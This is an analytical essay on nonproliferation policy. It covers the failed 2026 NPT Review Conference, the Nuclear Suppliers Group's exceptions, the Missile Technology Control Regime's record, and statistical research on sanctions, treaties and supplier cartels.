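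NPT membership is nearly universal. The UN counts 191 parties, including North Korea, and only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. But the Review Conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States blocked the 2015 text over a proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone, the subject of the 1995 promise. In 2022 Russia objected to references to Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear power station its troops had occupied.

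After the 2026 conference failed, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the treaty's legal obligations remain. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, finds such reassurance misguided, because a treaty also depends on its members continuing to accept its authority. He notes that three conferences in a row had never failed before. A single failure has meant little in the past. After the 1990 conference ended without agreement, South Africa, China and France all joined the treaty within two years.

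These conferences decide by consensus, which gives every party a veto, as MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* points out. An agreed document therefore reflects a good political climate. Because a single government can block the text, a failed conference is very weak evidence about the commitment of the other 190.

### What the 2026 drafts dropped

The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut the draft from 13 pages to 8, seeking a text everyone could accept. The table compares his first and last versions, using the published drafts and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

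| Subject | First draft | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's safeguards | Concern over the IAEA board's finding of non-compliance; support for diplomacy | Concern over "unresolved non-compliance" in general; Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | Its nuclear programme and the denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula | No mention |
| Attacks on nuclear facilities | Noted concern at the attacks on Iran; called for "maximum restraint" | Strongly urged states to refrain from attacks; did not name Iran |
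| American and Russian arsenals | Called for a successor to New START, the arms treaty that expired in February 2026 | Called for "constructive dialogue" among nuclear-weapon states |

The paragraph on North Korea was removed from the document on the final night, "apparently due to Russian objections", according to Flatoff and Kimball. Russia had been using North Korean shells and missiles in Ukraine for more than two years. South Korea's delegate said he deeply regretted that the document could not convey "even a simple message" about the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty and then tested a bomb.

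The final draft dropped the board's finding of non-compliance by Iran, but the same paragraph still expressed concern about non-compliance and named no country except Iran. Geo News (2026) reported that the draft no longer referred to Iran's non-compliance, which is true only of the board's finding. The text on Iran was shorter than before but no easier for Iran to accept. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, considered the new sentence much tougher in tone than earlier drafts, although it fell short of the condemnation that some Western and Gulf delegations wanted.

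### Who was to blame for the failure

Do Hung Viet said that nobody had blocked consensus, because he saw there was none and never put the document forward. He called the paragraph on Iran "a very important reason" for the lack of consensus but said other sections had caused difficulties too. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused to be named and wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli strikes, as an earlier version had done.

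Each government blamed its opponents. The American delegate said that his country had been ready to accept the final draft and that Iran had held the members "hostage". A State Department spokesman later blamed parties that failed to take the Iranian threat seriously, according to the Russian news agency TASS (2026). Russia's foreign ministry blamed the "rigid positions" of the United States and its allies, TASS reported, and Iran accused them of trying to legitimize unlawful attacks, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

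Outside analysts disagree about how much the dispute over Iran caused the failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Elbahtimy thinks several other disputes could also have blocked the text, which by then had few enthusiastic supporters. Rauf blames Russia and the United States equally for weakening the commitment to disarm. He quotes the American closing statement: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty." The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* says all five nuclear-weapon states worked to remove any promise to begin disarmament negotiations.

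Iran was probably the immediate cause, since its paragraph was the only one the president had left in brackets to mark disagreement. The loss of the disarmament commitments may explain why other governments did not press the United States and Iran harder to compromise. Goodman's advice would be difficult to follow, because a conference that reviews compliance can hardly avoid the countries accused of breaking the treaty.

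### Did exceptions weaken everyone else's commitment?

Critics of the NSG waiver argue that rewarding a nuclear-capable state outside the NPT gives the treaty's members less reason to keep their promises. The best evidence of such erosion comes from the suppliers.

In 2001 Russia sold fuel for India's Tarapur reactors under a clause that allows exceptional sales for safety. Almost every other NSG member thought the sale broke the guidelines, and Russia suspended supplies in 2004. When Russia invoked the same clause for the same reactors in 2006, hardly anyone objected. By then the United States and India had announced their nuclear deal, and the United States was seeking a much larger exception of its own.

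China's behaviour is harder to interpret. Pakistani officials said in 2006 that China planned to sell them more reactors but would announce the sales only after the Indian deal had gone through. China announced them in 2010. Hibbs suggests that China may have let the waiver pass partly to show that the full-scope safeguards rule was no longer absolute. China's plans predated the waiver, but the waiver probably made the other suppliers' objections easier to ignore.

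Australia cited the American deal with India when it changed its policy of refusing to sell uranium to countries outside the NPT. In November 2011 its prime minister, Julia Gillard, argued that the deal had effectively lifted the international ban on nuclear cooperation with India, and the next month her party dropped its opposition to such uranium sales.

All three cases concern sales of civil reactors or fuel. There is much less evidence that the waiver led any non-nuclear-weapon state to loosen its own restraint. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand criticized the push to favour India but stayed in both the NSG and the treaty. Other countries have refused new commitments. In its defence strategy of December 2008, three months after the waiver, Brazil rejected further treaty obligations until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Egypt has refused an Additional Protocol while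 Israel remains outside the treaty. Neither country gave the waiver as its main reason, and both kept their existing safeguards.

The strikes on Iran have also produced more complaints than known changes in policy. The Russian Federation (2026) told the Review Conference that the strikes had dealt the regime a "severe blow". Russia gave up nothing by saying so, since a nuclear-weapon state has no full-scope safeguards to abandon. Iran did change its conduct by suspending cooperation with inspectors, but it was the country under attack and had already restricted them before the bombing. It is too early to judge the effect on other countries, because a government that concluded it needed a bomb would have good reason to keep quiet and might take years to act.

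The official record is not enough to establish whether the exceptions weakened governments' commitment to the treaty. Nearly every party has stayed in, but a government might do so because it values the rules, relies on an ally or has no use for a bomb. A government that would have forgone nuclear weapons anyway could remain a member even if the exceptions had weakened its commitment.

### Consensus among rivals

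The NSG decides by consensus, so any member can block a new restriction or the removal of an old one. Even if India joined, it could not undo the 2011 restrictions without persuading all the other members. Members who want to make the Additional Protocol a condition of sale also need unanimous agreement.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their wider disputes out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The agreement began to break down in the 1990s, when the United States asked Russia to prove that its reactor sale to India predated the 1992 rule. Russia never produced the documents, and the sale went ahead. The group also stopped pursuing its complaint about China's later sales to Pakistan.

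The rivalry also affects membership. In 2015 China said it would not support India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group as long as the United States opposed China's entry into the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). China later demanded that India join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons. Some participants told Hibbs that China mainly wanted to deny a rival the prestige of membership.

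The NSG can still agree on technical changes, such as its 2025 change to the controls on turboexpanders, which needed the consent of Russia, China and the United States. Dealing with a particular country is harder. UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea made the NSG's lists binding on every UN member, but Russia and China deny that the sanctions on Iran are back in force. Under the NSG's guidelines, the two countries still should not sell Iran enrichment equipment, but each government decides for itself how to apply the guidelines.

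Officials Hibbs interviewed in 2017 were confident that no member would knowingly sell Trigger List goods to a country seeking nuclear weapons, but Russia has since signed a defence treaty with North Korea. Hibbs raised the possibility of giving the group a permanent secretariat or turning it into a treaty organization, but under the present rules Russia and China would also have to agree to either change.

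## The missile regime's record across countries

By the late 1970s, more than two dozen countries were moving into long-range rocketry, according to Karp's 2012 review of the MTCR's first 25 years. Most of the countries the regime targeted have since stopped, cut back or turned to peaceful uses. The MTCR's record therefore looks better across all countries than in India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran alone, but analysts disagree about how much the regime contributed to these changes.

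### Why the abandoned programmes ended

The best-known example is the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together until 1990. *Looking Back*, which Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu wrote for the Arms Control Association twenty years after the regime began, explains that the partners left for different reasons. Argentina's domestic politics had changed and its region had become safer. Egypt had made peace with Israel and was receiving about $2 billion a year in American aid. Iraq preferred to build its own missiles, and dismantling them took a war and several years of Security Council inspections.

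The table covers the main programmes that ended or shrank. It combines accounts by Sidhu, Karp and Spector. Spector takes the Taiwanese case from Dinshaw Mistry's book *Containing Missile Proliferation*.

| Country | What it gave up | Part played by refused technology | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Condor II, 1990 | Contributed | Political change at home; a safer region |
| Egypt | Its share in Condor II | Not clear | American aid; peace with Israel |
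| Iraq | Its missile arsenal, after 1991 | Little; it left Condor II to build its own | Defeat in war; UN inspections |
| Brazil | Two missile programmes, early 1990s | Contributed | Political change; a safer region; American help with space launchers |
| Taiwan | A satellite launcher that could have served as a missile, 1990 | Not clear | American diplomacy |
| South Africa | A ballistic missile and a related launcher, 1994 | Contributed | Political change; an American condition for joining the MTCR |
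| Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia | Soviet-made missiles, 1990s and early 2000s | None; they already had the missiles | Wish to join Western institutions |
| South Korea | Missiles above the MTCR threshold, 2001, for a time | Some; it had relied on American technology | Alliance with the United States; permission to build space launchers |
| Libya | Category I missiles, promised in 2003 and completed after 2011 | Contributed | Political change; wish to end its isolation |

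Sidhu writes that the technology embargo contributed to the outcomes in the strongest cases, and that the outcomes in Argentina, Brazil, Libya and South Africa owed at least as much to domestic politics and better regional security. Taken literally, this gives the embargo at most half the credit in those four countries, though nobody has measured the shares.

Karp adds that countries such as Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Taiwan stopped for reasons other than the difficulty of the engineering. Several countries that gave up missiles kept developing space launchers, which use much the same technology. Karp sees their retreat as proof that the norm against missiles had become strong. Their retreat while still capable of such work also suggests that denial had not raised C, the cost of production, above what these governments could pay. In the decision rule, V fell as wars became less likely,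 and B rose as Western governments offered more trade and cooperation.

South Korea's case is unusual because the United States gained influence by supplying technology. South Korea built missiles with American know-how and accepted limits on them in return, first in 1979 and again when it joined the regime in 2001. A country that has never received anything from a supplier is not bound by such an agreement.

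MTCR membership carries no right to technology, but individual governments bargained over admission. Brazil joined in 1995 after the United States agreed to help its space launch programme, whereas South Africa had to close its launcher programme to win American support. Karp defends such deals as essential to getting countries to comply. Brockmann, Bromley and Héau (2022), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads*, note that many governments consider whether a buyer belongs to the regime when they decide on export licences, so membership can help a country buy technology.

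### Spector's verdict and Sidhu's

Spector concluded in 2018 that governments had suppressed the spread of missiles for weapons of mass destruction "to a remarkable degree". He adds that outside events, including the collapse of the Soviet Union and changes of leadership in the countries concerned, aided virtually every success on his list. Sidhu partly agrees, accepting that the MTCR helped to reduce ballistic missile programmes. But he called the regime's achievements "minimal at best and dubious at worst" on the question of whether limiting missiles had limited the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

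Spector argues that the regime let diplomats take advantage of those events because it had already established which missiles were unacceptable. This is plausible but hard to test, because most of the successes date from the early 1990s, when the Cold War was ending and Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were also giving up nuclear ambitions. A government without a nuclear programme has less use for an expensive, inaccurate missile, whatever exporters decide.

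Spector's list also needs some correction. It includes a Chinese decision in 1992 not to transfer M-11 missiles to Pakistan, but China delivered M-11s in the early 1990s. He also counts Egypt among the countries without powerful missiles, because he considered its Soviet-made Scuds old and probably obsolete. But *Egypt's Missile Programs* (Lewis, Stein and LaFoy 2016) describes a "robust" ballistic missile programme dating from the 1960s, so Egypt may have kept working on missiles after it left the Condor II project.

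Sidhu goes too far when he suggests that the regime encouraged some of the programmes it was meant to stop. He points out that India, Israel and Pakistan all tested missiles within about two years of the MTCR's creation, and that India cited foreign embargoes as a reason to make its own components. But a missile that flies in 1988 or 1989 has usually been in development for years. The embargoes may well have had the much smaller effect of helping Indian scientists win money and political support.

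His complaint about the members' own companies is stronger. When Iraq listed its missile suppliers for the Security Council in December 2002, it named nine American companies, seven British and one French. All three countries were among the G7 members that originally agreed on the rules against selling missile technology.

Karp supplies the best evidence for Spector's view. By an American government estimate, roughly a dozen countries were actively considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s. In 2012 Karp thought only North Korea, Iran, India and Pakistan were possible candidates. These are the same four countries whose programmes continued after suppliers refused to help them. The regime's record is therefore good among countries that had other reasons to stop and poor among the rest. Karp's summary is that missile controls reduce tensions where possible and otherwise buy time.

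Karp thinks imports still mattered even in the hard cases. Chinese-made graphite vanes, which steer a rocket by deflecting its exhaust, were reportedly reaching Iran through North Korea as late as 2010. Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile expert he cites, replied that Iran's industry had passed the point at which export controls could stop it. On this view, the imports sped up Iran's progress but were not decisive.

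### How the answer changes with what is counted

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Countries considering intercontinental missiles | About 12 in the late 1980s | 4 in 2012 |
| States with cruise missiles | 3 in 1987 | 23 in 2021, plus one armed group |
| North Korea's longest-range missile | A Scud copy of about 300 km in the late 1980s | Intercontinental since 2017 |
| MTCR members | 7 in 1987 | 35 since 2016 |

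The cruise missile figures come from *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021). A cruise missile flies like a small pilotless aircraft, so its makers can use many parts from civil aviation. The 1987 count presumably leaves out anti-ship missiles, since Argentina had hit British ships with French Exocets in 1982, but the trend is still clearly upward. Wright also told Davenport and Kim (2021), in *Missile Proliferation Poses Global Risk*, that new types of land-attack cruise missile had appeared at about the same rate in the 2010s as in the decade before, so the spread was continuing but not obviously accelerating.

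Some countries that seemed to be successes for the regime went on to develop cruise missiles. Taiwan dropped its launcher but later developed cruise missiles, and in January 2021 it deployed one with a range of 1,200 km. South Korea developed cruise missiles while its ballistic missiles were under American limits. The United States raised the permitted range of those ballistic missiles to 800 km in 2012 and dropped the limits in May 2021. Both countries count as successes if the measure is ballistic missile programmes in 2005, but not if it is the ability to hit a target 1,000 km away.

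Richard Speier, who helped negotiate the guidelines, said the regime's founders set the payload threshold at 500 kg because that was the weight of a fairly crude nuclear weapon, and the range threshold at 300 km because that was the shortest strategically important distance in a likely nuclear theatre. Karp says the founders had already given up on stopping Soviet-made Scuds, which about a dozen countries owned in 1987, and wrote the rules to avoid confronting them. Scuds then spread further and caused more trouble than any other missile type.

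The regime's record looks much worse when ballistic missiles of any range are counted. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Overcoming current and future challenges linked to missile proliferation* (2025) lists ten Middle Eastern states that have them, including Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar. Spector's 2018 map, which concentrates on missiles above the Category I threshold, shows only five: Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Yemen.

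The regime did best against long-range ballistic missiles. These are the hardest to build and the least useful without a nuclear warhead, so many governments had little reason to keep pursuing them.

### Why restraint was weaker than for nuclear weapons

A government that builds missiles at home usually breaks no treaty promise, whereas most governments would have to break one to build a nuclear bomb. Many MTCR members have missiles themselves, and the United States supplies Britain with Trident submarine missiles. Sidhu argues that this division into haves and have-nots made the regime unpalatable even to countries that agreed with its principles. The NPT has the same division but at least includes a promise of disarmament talks.

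Missiles also contain nothing like uranium or plutonium for inspectors to measure. They are made from steel, aluminium, propellant chemicals and electronics, all of which also have civilian buyers. UN inspectors did supervise Iraq's missiles after 1991, but only because Iraq had lost a war. The MTCR has no permanent staff. France passes messages between the members, and a different country takes the chair every year or two. Brockmann and colleagues report that members have had to cancel annual meetings because nobody volunteered to chair them.

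Satellite programmes give states a respectable reason to keep developing missile technology. A state can test large engines, staging and guidance in a satellite programme and learn most of what it needs to build a long-range missile, although it would still need to design a warhead that survives re-entry. Iran put its first military satellite into orbit in 2020, and some of its launchers now use solid fuel, which would make them easier to convert into weapons.

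Armies also want missiles for ordinary wars. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but governments and armed groups regularly fire conventional missiles. By one estimate, 90% of the ballistic missiles used in combat between 1945 and 2017 were fired in the Middle East. A country with a weak air force, such as Iran, can use missiles instead of bombers. V is therefore substantial even for a government that never wants a nuclear warhead, and foreign pressure has to overcome it too.

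Finally, some of the most willing sellers were outside the regime. China promised in 1992 to follow the MTCR guidelines but did not accept the stricter version that members adopted the next year. It repeated its promise to stop missile exports in 1994, 1998 and 2000, while its companies kept selling missile-related goods to Iran, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria. In 2004 the Bush administration blocked China's application to join, fearing that China would use a member's veto to weaken the rules from inside. Karp considers this a missed opportunity, since every new member had needed some special accommodation.

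Newer suppliers have since appeared, including Iran, which has provided missiles or missile technology to armed groups in Lebanon, Yemen, Iraq, Gaza and Syria and trained some of them to build their own. UN experts reported in January 2021 that the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, could design and manufacture missiles and drones. Export controls written for governments with aerospace industries can do little to stop a workshop from building weapons out of simple components and a few imported parts.

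### The Hague Code of Conduct

In 1999 several European members of the MTCR, notably the Netherlands, proposed a code that countries outside the regime could also join. The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation opened for signature in November 2002, and 93 states signed at once. It had 145 subscribers by 2025.

Subscribers promise not to help other countries spread ballistic missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction. They also promise to use "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying such missiles, and to reduce their own stocks where possible. They notify one another before launching a ballistic missile or satellite and declare their missile policies each year.

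These commitments are voluntary, and no inspector checks compliance. The code allows subscribers to keep their missiles and does not cover cruise missiles. Karp thinks the approach of stigmatizing missile trade but not ownership had probably run its course by 2012. Only four Middle Eastern states subscribe: Iraq, Jordan, Qatar and Türkiye. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan remain outside, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests*.

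In July 2026 China launched a missile from a nuclear submarine into the Pacific after giving several countries in the region a few hours' notice. The following month, 41 states called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches, with details of the missile type and planned path (Gokce 2026, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*). China's disarmament ambassador rejected the statement and said nobody should question his country's "legitimate and reasonable defense modernization". China had never joined the Hague Code, so the 41 states could not accuse it of breaking the code.

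Launch notices can reduce the risk that one country mistakes another's test for an attack, but they don't prevent anyone from building a missile.

### American exceptions for friends

The United States did more than any other country to create the MTCR but has recently applied its rules more loosely, beginning with drones. In July 2020 the first Trump administration announced that it would treat large drones flying slower than 800 km per hour as Category II, which freed them from the strong presumption against export. Russia had been the main obstacle to changing the regime's rules. Close American allies had asked Washington not to act alone, according to Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*. The Biden administration kept the policy.

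On 3 January 2025 President Biden went beyond drones, signing a memorandum that allowed more Category I exports of military missiles, drones and space launchers to what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) called "certain partners with strong export control systems". The United States would still not support military missile programmes in countries outside the regime, or export complete factories able to produce a Category I system independently. The wording on factories seems a little narrower than the guidelines' ban on exporting production facilities.

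In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, Vann Van Diepen, a former senior American nonproliferation official, argues that the change will backfire on the United States. He says it undercuts the principle that a space launcher is as dangerous as a missile, which Western governments had used for decades to oppose launchers in Iran and North Korea. If Washington can help a friend's space programme at its own discretion, other suppliers can claim the same right to help their own friends' programmes.

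On 15 September 2025 the second Trump administration said it would review drone exports much as it reviews sales of crewed fighter aircraft such as the F-16 (Gordon 2025, *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*). The change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers (Kuramitsu 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Officials still have to consider whether a sale would spread weapons of mass destruction. In August 2026 the Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported that a new American defence-industrial strategy left room to ease restrictions on missile technology further.

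CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that these steps are too modest and calls for more radical reform. It describes the targeted spread of American missiles and drones to allies as "part of the solution". The argument is fairly strong for slow drones. China makes large drones and has reportedly exported them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) says press and expert reports also identify the United Arab Emirates as a supplier, though its government denies producing or exporting such systems. When a buyer can easily go elsewhere, the United States loses a sale by refusing and does little to restrain the buyer.

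The argument is weaker for ballistic missiles. In 2012 Karp found no sign that China or Russia was still selling complete large missiles, so a few suppliers' refusal to sell still mattered. Van Diepen warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing them for conventionally armed missiles. In 2025 the United States relaxed its own policy on some missile exports, although the MTCR's common guidelines have not changed.

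### Russia inside the regime

Russia joined the MTCR in 1995 after insisting on a say in its rules, and chaired it from October 2021 to October 2022. According to NTI, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov used the Sochi meeting that opened the term to note that no binding international agreement dealt with missile threats and to call for talks open to all countries. Alberque and Wright thought Russian interest might at least create an opening for smaller reforms.

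Four months later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, another member. Some contacts between Russia and the Western members stopped, according to Brockmann and colleagues. Their interviews suggest that technical experts still had useful discussions, and an updated control list was published in October 2022. But the members take every formal decision by consensus, so Russia can block new members, new controls or any criticism of itself.

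Russia's use of North Korean missiles in Ukraine did not break the MTCR guidelines, which restrict members' exports but not their imports.

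## Why most capable states have not built weapons: theory and statistics

The missile regime looks better when one counts abandoned programmes alongside its failures, and the same may be true of the nuclear arrangements. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran show how supplier denial can fail, but measuring how often it fails also requires counting the states that gave up early and those that never began. Leaving them out introduces selection bias, which can make denial look less effective than it is.

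Many states that could have built nuclear weapons have not. Roughly thirty have at some time run a plant that could enrich uranium or extract plutonium, though many of these plants were no bigger than a laboratory. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, gave them up. According to Brown University's Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen governments began bomb programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so in the following decades.

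### What delay can do

A refusal to sell can matter even if the buyer eventually succeeds without the purchase. In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), the political scientist Lisa Koch examines the secondary effects of supply controls. A programme that falls behind schedule ties up money and scientists, frustrates its sponsors, and faces more elections, coups and peace talks that could end it.

Suppose a government has a 5% chance each year of dropping its project for reasons unrelated to technology. The share of projects that survive T years is then 0.95^T. About 70% would last seven years, Hymans's average for the early successes, and 42% would last 17, his average for the later ones. The extra ten years would therefore end more than a quarter of all projects without making any of them impossible. The 5% is invented, and the real figure must vary widely between governments.

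It is harder to show that supplier denial caused the delays. Kemp estimates that Pakistan's centrifuge took six years to develop, compared with an average of two for simpler machines that countries designed themselves. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery largely blames the stolen plans for the slow progress. They were incomplete and described a complicated machine that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler centrifuge to follow them. In this case foreign technology seems to have slowed the programme.

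Montgomery also cites a count of at least 14 transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, and considers their success limited. This judgment is too harsh, since China, Israel and Pakistan all received such help and built bombs. There are too few projects to tell how many years of the average delay came from export controls.

### Threats that work before anyone carries them out

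Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thinks American sanctions have worked mostly by deterring countries that were never sanctioned. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, analysed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and his own data on American sanctions against nuclear programmes. Sanctions have a poor record once a programme is under way. They succeeded in three of the 22 cases (14%) in his later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, as Matthew Fuhrmann notes in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*.

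Miller argues that the threat of sanctions will probably deter a government from starting a weapons program if the government believes the threat and relies heavily on American trade, aid and troops. Congress made the threat believable in the later 1970s by writing penalties into law. The governments that still start programs tend to have few ties to the United States, so the sanctions that follow usually fail.

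The invented figures below show how this could hide a successful policy.

| | Heavily dependent on the United States | Less dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments that want a bomb | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Deterred by the threat of sanctions | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Start a programme and suffer sanctions | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Give up under sanctions | 2 | 0 | 2 |

An analyst who looked only at the sanctions that the United States imposed would find two successes in 16, about 13%. The policy actually stopped 26 governments out of 40, or 65%, because the threat of sanctions deterred 24 before any were imposed. But the analyst would find the same 13% if only 16 governments had ever wanted a bomb and the threat had deterred nobody. The low success rate is therefore compatible with Miller's argument but doesn't support it.

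Miller's better evidence is that after 1976, governments dependent on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than others were. The pattern holds whether or not his statistical models include NPT membership. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, adds that a threat of sanctions can stop an existing programme if a dependent government had underestimated the risk of them. South Korea and Taiwan are examples, because both began their programmes before Congress passed the sanctions laws. Fuhrmann, in a review, infers from Miller's book that the world would have far more than nine nuclear powers without American policy, but Miller's correlations can't show how many more.

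Miller's measure of dependence also includes American troops, who both protect the host country and give Washington leverage over it. A government that hosts them has more to lose by building a bomb and less need of one, so it is hard to separate its fear of sanctions from its confidence in American protection. The effect of sanctions is also hard to isolate because Congress acted within a few years of the NPT's entry into force and the founding of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Fuhrmann would like to add a variable for the years after 1970 to capture the treaty's effect, but he concedes that it would overlap heavily with Miller's variable for the years after 1976.

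The argument helps explain why civil nuclear power has led to so few bombs. A power programme gives a country engineers and equipment it could use for weapons. But Miller argues in a separate study that it also makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more damaging, presumably because reactors often need foreign fuel and parts. In the decision rule, a power programme lowers C, the cost of production, but raises P, the expected punishment.

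He is less convincing when he argues that rewards work less well than sanctions, citing France and Pakistan among his examples. Andrew Coe objects, in Saunders and colleagues, that both countries expected to receive the benefits whether or not they stopped, so the offers gave them no reason to stop.

Ariel Petrovics reached a conclusion much closer to Coe's. Her *Nuclear (De)Proliferation* (2018) uses more than 8,000 observations, each of one country in one year, from 1945 to 2012. It finds that the most common coercive tactics were more likely to encourage proliferation than to reverse it, and recommends reducing a government's demand for weapons instead of its capability. Her *The Right Tool* (2021) finds that offers of lasting cooperation have the best prospects, although some rewards fail and some punishments work.

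Part of her disagreement with Miller may come from the selection problem. If governments impose sanctions mainly on the most stubborn states, sanctions will look less effective than they are. The 8,000 observations also contain much less information than 8,000 independent ones would, since only ten states ever acquired the bomb and a country's situation usually changes little from year to year.

Sanctions also need a believable promise of relief. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, points out that Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 war, yet the sanctions stayed in place and an invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003. Other governments could reasonably conclude that giving up their programmes would not end the pressure.

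### Does joining the treaty change anything?

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* makes the simplest case for the NPT. More than 190 countries have signed, only one has withdrawn, and none has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea comes closest to an exception, since it secretly separated plutonium as a member, but it tested a bomb only after announcing its withdrawal. A government that knows from inspections that its rival isn't building a bomb also has less reason to want one, so the treaty can reduce V, the weapon's value, as well as increase P.

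The treaty's effect is hard to measure because governments choose whether to join. If 150 governments that never wanted a bomb sign and five that do want one stay out, members will look far more restrained than non-members even if the treaty has no effect.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each state's willingness to accept such commitments from its record of joining other treaties, and accounted for it when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison because it removes some of the effect of governments' differing willingness to join treaties.

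Adjusting for a government's general attitude to treaties can't fully separate the NPT's effect from the government's existing interest in a bomb. That attitude may reveal little about how much the government wants one, which can change quickly when an ally offers protection or an enemy tests. Outside pressure can also lead a state to join. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while the United States and Canada were pressing it to accept limits on its nuclear programme. The treaty may well have made South Korea's restraint more durable, but in a statistical model, restraint that the pressure produced could look like an effect of the treaty. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* makes a similar point about the Cold War, when American pressure made nuclear weapons less attractive to allies and American guarantees made them less necessary.

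CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether statistics can measure the treaty's effect. It cites Fuhrmann and Lupu's summary of 13 quantitative studies, which reached varied results. Comparing members with non-members is nearly impossible today because only four states have never joined and three of them already have nuclear weapons. Researchers have to rely on the treaty's first decades, when more states were outside it, but American law and the export rules also changed in those years.

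The effects of the treaty and of sanctions may reinforce one another. Fuhrmann suggests that the treaty makes sanctions easier to justify, because a government that has promised not to build a bomb can hardly claim that the rules are unclear. If so, it is hard to separate how much of the restraint came from the treaty and how much from sanctions.

### When great powers cooperate

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In their account, each superpower might have liked its own friends to have the bomb, but the other would have responded by letting its friends have it too. Neither would have gained much of an advantage, and both would have lost influence over states that could now defend themselves.

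Suppose, using invented numbers, that if only one superpower's friends get the bomb, that superpower gains 2 and its rival loses 4. If both groups of friends get it, each superpower loses 2, and if neither group does, nothing changes. Whatever the rival does, each superpower is better off in the short run letting its friends go ahead, so without an understanding to hold them back, both lose 2. But the two expect to deal with each other for years. A superpower that breaks the understanding gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 every year after that, so it does better to keep its word as long as it values next year's result at least half as much as this year's.

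American records suggest that officials did reason this way. President Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for nuclear help. A committee that President Johnson appointed after China's 1964 test recognized that the United States could prevent proliferation only with Soviet cooperation. Coe and Vaynman found that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed nuclear weapons for every state that did not already have them, even those it only suspected of interest.

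Their model and historical evidence explain why the superpowers wanted to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons, but don't estimate how many would otherwise have built them. An agreement between two suppliers also can't bind a third. France helped Israel's nuclear program, and China helped Pakistan's.

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) examines what countries could buy. Sellers competing for market share offer lower prices and looser conditions, and buyers can play them off against one another. A buyer with ten suppliers can choose four bidders in 210 ways, while a buyer with only four suppliers has one choice. Great powers can restrain this competition by organizing the suppliers into a cartel, and Gheorghe describes the Nuclear Suppliers Group as one. She argues that this is easiest when one power dominates and hardest when several are intense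 rivals.

She identified who supplied each of the world's 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. After 1974, sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants dropped steeply, and new nuclear states appeared much less often. The rates in the table are calculated from her counts.

| Period | Great powers | New nuclear states | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
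| 1945–74 | Two, intense rivals | 7 | One every 4 years |
| 1975–90 | Two, milder rivals | 2 | One every 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | One dominant | 1 | One in 24 years |

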